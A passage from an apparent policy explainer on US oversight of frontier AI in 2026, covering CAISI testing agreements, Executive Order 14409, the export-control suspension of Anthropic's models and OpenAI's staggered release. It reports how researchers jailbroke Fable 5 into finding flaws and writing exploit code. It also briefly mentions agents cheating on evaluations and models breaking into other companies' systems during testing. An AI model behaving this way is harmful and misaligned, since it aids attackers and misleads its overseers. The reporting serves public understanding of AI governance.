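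The next Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, was harder to test. Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026 but planned to publish the weights up to 11 days later. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which appeared in between, says the testers ran only a selection of hacking tests because of how the model was hosted. One was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, GLM-5.2 averaged 11, and the best American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of 10 attempts, while the two strongest American models completed it in six and seven out of 10.

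These results don't translate directly to real attacks. The simulated network has no defenders, sets off no alarms and contains a route its designers put there on purpose. However, the testers stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), and an attacker with more money could let the model continue. Cheating can also inflate test scores, and CAISI has published research on agents that cheat on standard evaluations.

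### What the agreements leave out

The government probably learns more about models' dangerous abilities from this testing than it did from the reporting requirement. CAISI chooses the tests itself rather than relying on companies' own results, can get some safeguards switched off, and can compare rival companies' models on the same tasks.

The agreements apply only to companies that want them. NIST calls them voluntary, and Meta still had not signed one seven weeks after the May announcement. The only pressure Stanciuc described was a series of emails. CAISI's documented mandate includes no power to fail a model or delay its release.

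The agreements' texts are secret, so their other limits can only be inferred. It seems very likely that the developer chooses which models to offer for testing and when, because NIST's announcements mention no deadline and no requirement to offer every model. If an agreement does contain a deadline, the public cannot tell whether a company missed it.

The 2024 announcement also described access in relation to public release. A company can use a model internally for months before releasing it, or never release it, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether the agreement would cover such a model. Developers have let CAISI evaluate some unreleased models, but those evaluations don't show how many others exist or how long a company had been using a model before CAISI saw it.

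Testing also reveals only what a finished or nearly finished model can do. Nothing NIST has published about the agreements mentions the other subjects of the old reporting duty, such as training plans, computing clusters and the protection of weights. A model's answers over a cloud connection don't show where its weights are stored or what the company will train next. The security tests don't show how well the weights are protected either, since a model that resists every jailbreak can still have weights that are easy to steal.

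The secret texts may cover some of this. NIST wrote that the 2026 agreements support "information-sharing" but did not specify what information. Companies may also volunteer their plans in conversation with officials. CAISI would still have no obvious way to check what they told it, whereas section 705 of the DPA allows inspections.

The consequences of leaving an agreement must also be partly inferred. Jackson described the first two memoranda as having no legal force or penalties. For the renegotiated and new agreements, the only public evidence on this point is that NIST calls them voluntary. They might contain binding clauses on narrower matters, such as how CAISI protects a company's secrets. No known clause would penalise a developer for withdrawing, or for staying and offering CAISI fewer models.

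## What does the June 2026 executive order ask developers to share?

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, asks developers to give the government early access to models with advanced hacking ability. It does not ask them to report training runs, computing clusters or who holds a model's weights.

### Why the White House acted

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. A legal analysis on Mondaq attributes the order to models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, that could find serious software flaws and exploit them at scale without human direction.

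A software company can use such a model to find and fix flaws, and a criminal can use it to find the same flaws and break in. If everyone gets the model on the same day, the criminal has an advantage, because writing a fix and getting customers to install it can take weeks. Giving defenders the model first lets them start earlier. The government also wanted to use Mythos itself. In early May, the White House was looking for ways around a ban on federal agencies using Anthropic's products, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

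Officials were still deciding how much control the government should have over new models. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that the White House was considering an order that would require developers to get approval before deploying a model. Some officials preferred that the government see new models first but not be able to block them, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). *White House Briefs AI Companies on Plan to Review Models Before Release*, by Schwartz and Palazzolo, reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy in the White House, briefed OpenAI, Anthropic and the smaller developer Reflection AI on the plans.

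Trump was due to sign an order in May but called off the signing at the last minute, and the draft leaked. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* relays one explanation from Politico, that the leading AI chief executives could not attend the ceremony. Leodex's *Trump Signs AI Executive Order on Cybersecurity and Model Review* reports that Trump feared parts of the draft would slow American AI and help China, and that the final version keeps the review voluntary for this reason. But the review was voluntary in the May draft too, and the draft's sentence disclaiming any licensing requirement appears word for word in the signed order.

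The review was shortened from 90 days to 30, according to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong. For companies that release new models every few months, 90 days would have been a long wait. Thirty days is probably enough to run a set of benchmarks, but it leaves less time for red-teamers, who have to invent their own attacks. The Congressional Research Service says one potential gap in the order is that the review may be too short to identify the risks.

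### What section 3 provides

Section 3 of the order, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), contains the provisions on frontier models. It gives the work to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which must consult several others, including NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

They first had to develop a classified benchmarking process for "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify, although CAISI tests for both abilities under its own agreements.

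Unlike the computing threshold in Biden's order, this one can cover a capable model trained with little computing power. But it applies only once there is a model to test, and developers who have not seen the threshold can't compare their own results with it. The agencies are to share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate".

The NSA director makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others, but the wording leaves some doubt about what it covers. Read literally, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, and the order doesn't name anyone to decide whether a particular model has passed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reads the clause as having the director both set the threshold and decide which models pass it, which is the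 most natural way to make the system work.

The order also gave the agencies until 1 August to design a voluntary framework with developers, through which a developer could:

- ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model
- give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners"
- work with the government to choose the trusted partners that get early access

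Under the order, the government gets access before a model's release to trusted partners, though news reports often mention only the public release. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to selected banks and software companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October. The government could have it from 2 August, 30 days before the partners and 60 days before the public. If the 30 days were counted back from public release, the government and the partners would get the model on the same day.

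"Up to" also makes 30 days a maximum, so a developer that provided a model only two days before its trusted partners received it would still be within the order's terms. Because the period counts back from a planned release, it doesn't obviously apply to internal deployment, where a developer uses a model inside the company and may have no release date. The developer could ask whether such a model is covered, but the order doesn't describe any access that would follow.

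Section 3 requires "appropriate" protection for what companies share, including safeguards for confidentiality and intellectual property and against insider misuse. But under section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A developer couldn't rely on the order in court if an agency kept a model for 40 days or leaked its details, although a separate contract or statute might help. By contrast, a criminal penalty for leaks protected companies that reported under section 705 of the DPA.

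### The licensing disclaimer and the missing statute

Section 3(c) states that the section does not authorise any mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing AI models. The order cites no specific statute, only the president's authority under "the Constitution and the laws of the United States". Biden had cited the DPA because he was imposing a duty on companies, but Trump needed no equivalent to invite them to cooperate.

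The disclaimer has less effect than it might seem to. Just Security, an online journal of national security law, argues that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without an existing statute or a new one from Congress. If so, section 3(c) disclaims a power the president did not have. It also applies only to section 3, while section 5 preserves agencies' authority under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export control law to force two Anthropic models off the market.

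### Other requests to industry

Section 2 of the order sets up a clearinghouse for software flaws, run by the Treasury with help from the NSA and others. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily. The clearinghouse coordinates the search for flaws so that organisations don't scan the same software at once, then confirms the flaws and helps distribute the fixes. Developers that join would presumably share the flaws their models have found rather than information about the models themselves. The section also directs officials to help state and local authorities, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate.

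Three days later, on 5 June, Trump issued National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which concerns the government's own use of AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, it directs national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. It also directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI technology. That work could include joint testing and information sharing, so the government may learn something about how developers protect their model weights, which Biden's order had required them to report. But the memorandum seems to rely on companies' cooperation, and it is unclear what they have shared under it.

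Developers that join the voluntary framework may also reveal more than section 3 mentions. The Congressional Research Service expects they could face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and red-team results.

### What is known of the framework

A White House official announced on 3 August that the agencies had met the deadline, but the administration has refused to publish the framework. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft (Axios, *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Days before the announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during testing (Rozen, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, Reuters, 2026). The day after the announcement, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft,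 Nvidia and some smaller companies (Forlini, *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026).

The document is seven pages long, bears the date 31 July 2026 and has the title "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Most of what outsiders know about its contents comes from people who attended the August meetings and spoke to reporters, mainly for Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026). Their account differs from the order in several ways:

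| | Order 14409 | Framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of hacking ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| Stage of development | Developers can ask about models still under development | Officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible |
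| Handling of models | "Appropriate" protections | High-security storage, limits on employees' access and detailed access logs |
| Responsible officials | NSA director makes the determination | Various officials take part in the review |

The reported definition doesn't mention hacking, so it could cover biological or other risks. But the sources may have left hacking out because everyone at the meeting took it for granted. According to Axios, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

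The preference for versions close to release makes sense for testing, because developers keep changing a model until late in development and early results may not apply to the finished product. But it also means the government learns about a model after the developer has made most of the important decisions, and perhaps after months of internal deployment.

Axios does not specify whose employees the limit on access covers. If it covers only government staff, it is an ordinary precaution against leaks. But if it also covers the developer's staff, the framework restricts internal deployment during the review, which the order never mentions.

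The framework departs most clearly from the order by excluding open-weight models. Three people familiar with the policy described this exclusion to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett for *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to these models. The exclusion makes little practical difference for Chinese developers. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3, since it relies on companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government.

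The exclusion is harder to defend for American open-weight models. The government could test them before release, just as it tests closed models, and testing would arguably matter more because a developer can't recall weights that people have downloaded. The best argument for leaving them out is that they are less capable, but that argument may not hold for long, since CAISI estimates that DeepSeek V4 is only about eight months behind.

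### How the government chooses trusted partners

The best evidence of how the system works in practice comes from a lawsuit. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework and related records under the Freedom of Information Act in August and sued on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, but it had to provide an index describing them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the index.

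Of the 30 records, 28 are messages to AI developers identifying the trusted partners cleared to receive a covered model before release. The messages are dated from 25 June to 17 September, and all but one are emails. The government said the names came from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. It appears that a developer submits a list of customers and the government replies with the ones it has cleared. The order describes this as collaboration, but the index suggests that the government makes the final decision.

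The dates suggest that officials worked out the practice with individual companies before writing it down. The government was clearing partners more than a month before it finished the framework, and the earliest message is from the day before OpenAI began a limited launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

The government also withheld a draft executive order dated 24 May. The draft includes discussion between the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch on the law. The government identified this draft as the record covering the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse. The index does not list any later or fuller legal analysis the government may have.

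Nobody outside the process knows whether a foreign government can be a trusted partner. Britain's AI Security Institute has tested American models before release, and the order neither mentions nor forbids such arrangements. If the institute counted as a trusted partner, the US government would get access before it did. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the European Union declined to comment and Britain did not respond. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), written for the legal site Lawfare, still listed sharing with foreign governments among the unanswered questions.

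### Should the framework be secret?

There is a good case for keeping parts of the system secret. Developers could train on a published benchmark or aim just below a published threshold. Foreign intelligence services might also learn from the test tasks which attack methods the NSA knows about. Thieves could use a list of trusted partners to identify banks and utilities with access to a powerful hacking model that is not yet on sale. Some of those partners probably guard that access less carefully than the developer does.

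The government cited similar concerns in its October letter to Protect Democracy. It claimed that disclosure could be expected to cause "grave damage to national security" and that the lists of partners contained confidential business information. It also claimed that it could not separate any part of the 60 pages for release.

That last claim is the hardest to accept. The framework is supposed to cover how a developer approaches the government, how long the government keeps a model and how officials protect it. Some of the security arrangements may be sensitive, but the order already outlines the rest. The government withheld the framework partly under the exemption for classified national security information, yet the order designates only the benchmarking process and threshold as classified. In August a White House official told Axios that the administration would not necessarily "broadcast"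 things to everyone just because they were unclassified. The government may have classified the document later, or classified only parts of it, but the remark suggests that officials had decided against publication for other reasons.

The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration refused in October to release information about it, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy the month before. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for refusing.

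The objections have come from the left and the right. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), 28 organisations asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework's standards, requirements, structure and operational details. The signatories included the Center for American Progress and Americans for Prosperity, whose sister foundation had opposed Biden's proposed reporting rule. The coalition accepted that the government might have legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but argued that Congress needs the framework while it works on AI legislation and that rules shared only with the largest companies could entrench them.

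The argument about competition is strong. Gold (2026) reports in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that officials have generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the discussions. A small developer whose model turned out to be good at hacking would not know the terms of its larger rivals' dealings with the government, or how to get its own customers cleared. Representative Lori Trahan wants a civilian agency to oversee AI "where it can be seen and questioned" (quoted by Nolan, 2026, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*), and has co-sponsored a bill to do this, the FRONTIER Act.

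Publication would not answer the Federation of American Scientists' main objection, which is that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody with the right expertise outside the process can catch a mistake. The director must consult other officials, but they are all part of the same administration. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments before the agencies decide. These centres have secure facilities and can do classified work, so the benchmark could stay secret. The federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners, which would show companies how to qualify without revealing who has. Outside assessors would slow the review, and 30 days is already short. They would also be more independent of AI developers than of the government, because the centres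 the federation names work under contracts with the Defense Department, which includes the NSA.

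## Can a developer refuse?

Order 14409 sets no penalty for a developer that stays out of the voluntary framework or releases a model against officials' wishes. Two cases from June 2026 help show how free developers are to refuse in practice. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to limit a launch at the government's request.

### The letter to Anthropic

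Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block hacking tasks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that use the model to find and fix software flaws.

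Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive passed the finding to officials, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

In Axios' *Scoop*, an administration official said that the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release and sent the letter when that failed. It is not clear whether officials asked before 9 June, when a pause would have meant a delay, or afterwards, when it would have meant a withdrawal. Anthropic's public statements don't mention the request, but the company did say that it spent weeks before the launch testing Fable 5's safeguards with the US government and others. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives,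 two from each party, wrote to Commerce Secretary Lutnick to ask whether his department had sought a voluntary pause and how long Anthropic had had to respond (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Commerce does not seem to have published a reply.

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence from Commerce before giving either model to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but didn't explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone that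 night. Its older models stayed available.

### How an export-control letter works

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. BIS normally controls exports through published rules that apply to every company, but it can also tell one company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. The company must then stop those exports until it gets one. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to block sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. The letter could cover people in the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports". Under this rule, the law firm Steptoe explains, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as an export to that person's home country.

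The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

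Neither ground fits well. Anthropic's customers send questions to its computers and receive answers, but they do not receive the weights. BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred, and that advice is still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors think BIS lacks that power now. The military intelligence rule applies to particular countries, whereas Lutnick's letter covered all foreigners. Mayer Brown does accept that the models' reported hacking ability gives the worry about foreign intelligence services some factual basis.

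No court seems to have ruled on any of this. The one known lawsuit came from a customer, Legion LegalTech, which asked a federal court on 23 June to vacate the order (The Next Web, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which may have left the court with nothing to decide.

### Anthropic's answer, and how the matter ended

Anthropic complied with the directive but disputed the reason for it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the jailbreak as narrow, essentially a request that the model read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic later tested other models and found that less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could also write the same demonstration of an attack. The company argued that if a narrow jailbreak were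 enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. It wanted Congress to give the government the power to block unsafe models under a transparent and fair process.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a lot of money at stake. Still, anyone with access to the other models and Amazon's report could check the results, and the government has not publicly contradicted them.

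The government also had concerns beyond the jailbreak. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own national security systems. If that was the main concern, better filters on Fable 5 would not have resolved it, because the government wanted time. Officials also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). An export control suits this concern better than it suits the jailbreak, but the concern would hardly require withdrawing Fable 5 from the public. Anthropic had also made part of the government's argument itself. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) pointed out that the company had introduced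 Mythos in April as too dangerous for broad release.

On 26 June, after two weeks of talks, Lutnick partly relented. He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for more than 100 listed American companies and agencies, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed restricted. Lutnick also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

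Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, Commerce's own testers considered the original safeguards strong, even though their weakness had supposedly justified the recall.

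Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to models that materially advance abilities relevant to national security, notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued earlier practice. Lutnick announced that Commerce had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", in a post quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Is Back With New Usage Limits And Safeguards*. Although a licence was no longer required, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have Mythos 5.

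### The request to OpenAI

Before OpenAI's planned release of GPT-5.6, two White House offices, the National Cyber Director's and the one for science policy, asked the company to start with a small group of government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. That is true only if officials approached Anthropic after 9 June. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the model on 24 June with Lutnick, who reportedly wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had "tested and approved" it.

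The preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick eased the controls on Mythos 5. It went to around 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reported that OpenAI gave the government the customers' names and the government gave feedback.

OpenAI presented this as a voluntary, short-term step. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. Altman called the limited launch "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress, and wrote that the company had been planning open access. OpenAI judged that Sol, the most powerful version, had not reached the "critical" level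 of hacking ability in its safety policy. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete attack on its own.

CAISI ran more tests during the preview, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told reporters that the administration had approved the release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and GPT-5.6 went on general release two days later. A White House official denied any approval: "No such permission is required or granted." The official added that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

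OpenAI, however, said it had received a green light from the government, according to *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.* (Smillie, 2026). Altman did not specify the changes OpenAI made during the talks, so outsiders cannot judge whether the 13 days made the model safer. He thought testing was good as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick", and expected the next release to go more smoothly.

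### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic had been fighting the Defense Department for months before Lutnick's letter. The company let the military use its Claude models, but not for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted contracts to allow any lawful use. On 24 February 2026 he gave Anthropic until the 27th to accept, and the company refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

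At the February meeting, Hegseth threatened to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk and to invoke the DPA, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Bloomberg Government's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). Hegseth said the DPA would let the government compel Anthropic to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms, according to Rozenshtein's *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026). The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats the model as a danger to the military and the second treats it as essential. Hegseth was also threatening to use the act to obtain the technology, which is quite different from using section 705 to ask questions about it.

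On 3 March, Hegseth determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump had already told all federal agencies to stop using them.

The courts have disagreed about the label, which rests on two statutes. Anthropic's challenge under one of them is in a federal court in California (Parloff, *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*, 2026). A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of executive power, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). But on 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's action under the other statute by two votes to one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States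 Department of War*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

Some people in the industry saw the June letter as more punishment for the same quarrel, which allies of the administration denied. OpenAI's treatment counts against the quarrel being the only cause, because the government also held back OpenAI's model even though the company had agreed to supply the Pentagon with AI for classified work. The quarrel could still explain why Anthropic got an order with criminal penalties and OpenAI got a request, but so could timing, because Anthropic's models were already on the market and OpenAI's was not.

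### Is this licensing in all but name?

The Center for American Progress argues that the steps together amount to a licensing system, although it accepts that no single step created one. In its view, the president now determines what standards the most powerful models must meet, who gets them early and when the public can have them. OpenAI may have agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The center mainly fears that a president acting in secret could abuse this power, for example by approving one company's model and holding back a competitor's, or by giving one political party early access before an election. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

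The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) makes the same charge from the right. It describes the June order as having established an involuntary system of preapproval, and treats the Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 episodes as proof. It objects more to the content of the controls than to their existence, arguing that nobody, seemingly including the administration, knows what a developer must do to get approval.

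The administration's defenders can point to the order's licensing disclaimer and to the lack of a statute authorising a licensing system. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicted that, without such a statute, courts would immediately frustrate any permitting process. This is a good argument that the government may not require permission, but a much weaker one that developers can safely act without it. Commerce found a statute of doubtful relevance, acted on a Friday evening, and settled with Anthropic before any court could test its reasoning. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon's label is still going after more than half a year. A company that loses sales of its best model every day has good reason to negotiate rather than litigate, and Anthropic had also just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

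Another defence is that each action answered a specific danger. Commerce had a report of a Fable 5 jailbreak, and a source told Axios that the government intervened with OpenAI because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. This defence has some merit, since both models were unusually good at hacking and both restrictions ended within three weeks. But Anthropic's tests suggest that the jailbreak revealed nothing special about Fable 5. The explanation for GPT-5.6 also supports the critics, because the source added that "this is what's happening with models of that caliber", which describes a practice for a whole class of models. Requiring the government's agreement before the release of any model above a certain ability would be licensing, even if officials called it something else.

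The critics' claim that fear explains OpenAI's cooperation is only partly supported. The company was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic's shutdown. Large developers may also see advantages in the arrangement. Just Security argues that a partnership with the White House can protect their position against smaller competitors, and cites an OpenAI executive's plan to push for mandatory evaluations. But working with officials is different from agreeing to hold back a launch, which Altman clearly had not wanted to do.

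The evidence supports a narrower claim than the Center for American Progress makes. The government has been able to delay or restrict the release of closed American models with hacking ability close to that of Mythos, and the company that reportedly refused a request lost its models for 19 days. The government was also still sending messages clearing trusted partners in September. Participation in these cases was legally voluntary, but developers had less choice than that word suggests.

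But a licensing system also tells companies when to apply and what standard to meet. Anthropic launched Fable 5 without a licence, and no known rule required it to seek one beforehand. There is no public evidence of similar pressure on developers of weaker models. If the Foundation for American Innovation is right that nobody knows the requirements, the arrangement is in that respect worse for developers than licensing. The Brennan Center's description seems about right: developers can apparently release a model over the government's objections, but they know they risk legal and financial retaliation.

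### Pressure on release, not on reporting

Both cases concerned who could use a finished model. Reddie sees this as part of a wider shift in policy focus from models and hardware to access to them. The focus on access also limits what the government can learn from such pressure.

Lutnick's letter affected internal deployment by barring Anthropic's foreign employees from using the models. Its reported terms did not require the company to disclose how its other staff used them, or how long it had used them before 9 June. The letter also did not require any of the reports on training, clusters and weights that were mandatory under Biden's order. Anthropic's later promises cover testing before broad release, jailbreaks, misuse and joint research, but none commits the company to report what it plans to train. OpenAI showed officials its launch plans and its models' abilities, which is also information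 about a product nearly ready for sale.

The government could ask for more in exchange for dropping its objections. A developer eager to launch might well agree to describe its next training run or let officials inspect its security. But this would depend on what officials thought to ask for in each negotiation, and on the developer having something to release. A company that trains a powerful model and keeps it for its own American staff needs no export licence and has no launch to delay. By contrast, the government can use Section 705 of the DPA to question a company about a model it has not yet built or never intends to sell.

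## Is the testing centre able to do the work, and is it independent?

CAISI has skilled testers but too little money to test widely. It also has little protection from the White House, which has removed one director, halted some of the centre's publications and built closer ties with its senior staff.

### Money and staff

CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 30 September. Congress provided $10 million, and the other $5 million was one year's share of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press report carried by ABC News, put the budget at $10 million a year. Both figures may be right, because the loan covered only 2025 and 2026, and a stopgap law is holding agencies at their 2026 funding until 11 December. If nothing has replaced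 the loan, CAISI has lost a third of its budget.

Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times CAISI's budget according to the Associated Press, and almost six times according to Transformer's July 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The two comparisons use different figures for CAISI's budget, but both put the British budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million. Transformer also reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff.

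CAISI doesn't seem to publish a headcount, but its budget roughly limits how many staff it can have. IFP estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people and $10 million for fewer than 30, with nothing left for computing. Cheaper staff, or people on loan from other agencies, could raise the number somewhat.

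The government hasn't disclosed how many models it asks this team to test. CAISI has agreements with five American developers and also tests Chinese models. It had completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026, or about two a month since the first agreements in August 2024. Some take much longer than others. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, 22 days after its release, according to NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). An evaluation of that length would use up most of the 30 days the June order allows for early access, and a small team would struggle if several developers planned launches for the same month.

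IFP costed the tasks that the AI Action Plan and Commerce Secretary Lutnick have given CAISI. A minimal centre, able to run basic tests for the most serious risks, would need $26 million a year, and one able to do every task would need $84 million. IFP wants Congress to spend more on CAISI, and its higher figure includes work on international standards that has little to do with testing models. But running evaluations and tracking the state of AI alone would cost $13.7 million, nearly all of CAISI's 2026 budget, and building the tests would cost another $24.6 million.

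The administration accepts that CAISI needs more money. It requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, including $16 million to expand rapid testing of frontier models, assessments of Chinese models and tracking of AI progress. It prepared the request before Anthropic released Mythos Preview. In the House, the AI Security and Innovation Act would give CAISI $20 million, the most that the appropriations committee's ceiling allows. The shortage predates this administration. Fortune (2026) cites a 2024 Washington Post investigation, which found that budget constraints had left NIST understaffed in key areas of technology.

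Expertise is less of a problem. Transformer reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. Yet the safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit the British institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. CAISI may still have found some, since it reports to developers in confidence and both companies have described earlier flaws it helped to uncover. But the difference in credited findings is consistent with CAISI being the smaller institute.

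### Turnover at the top

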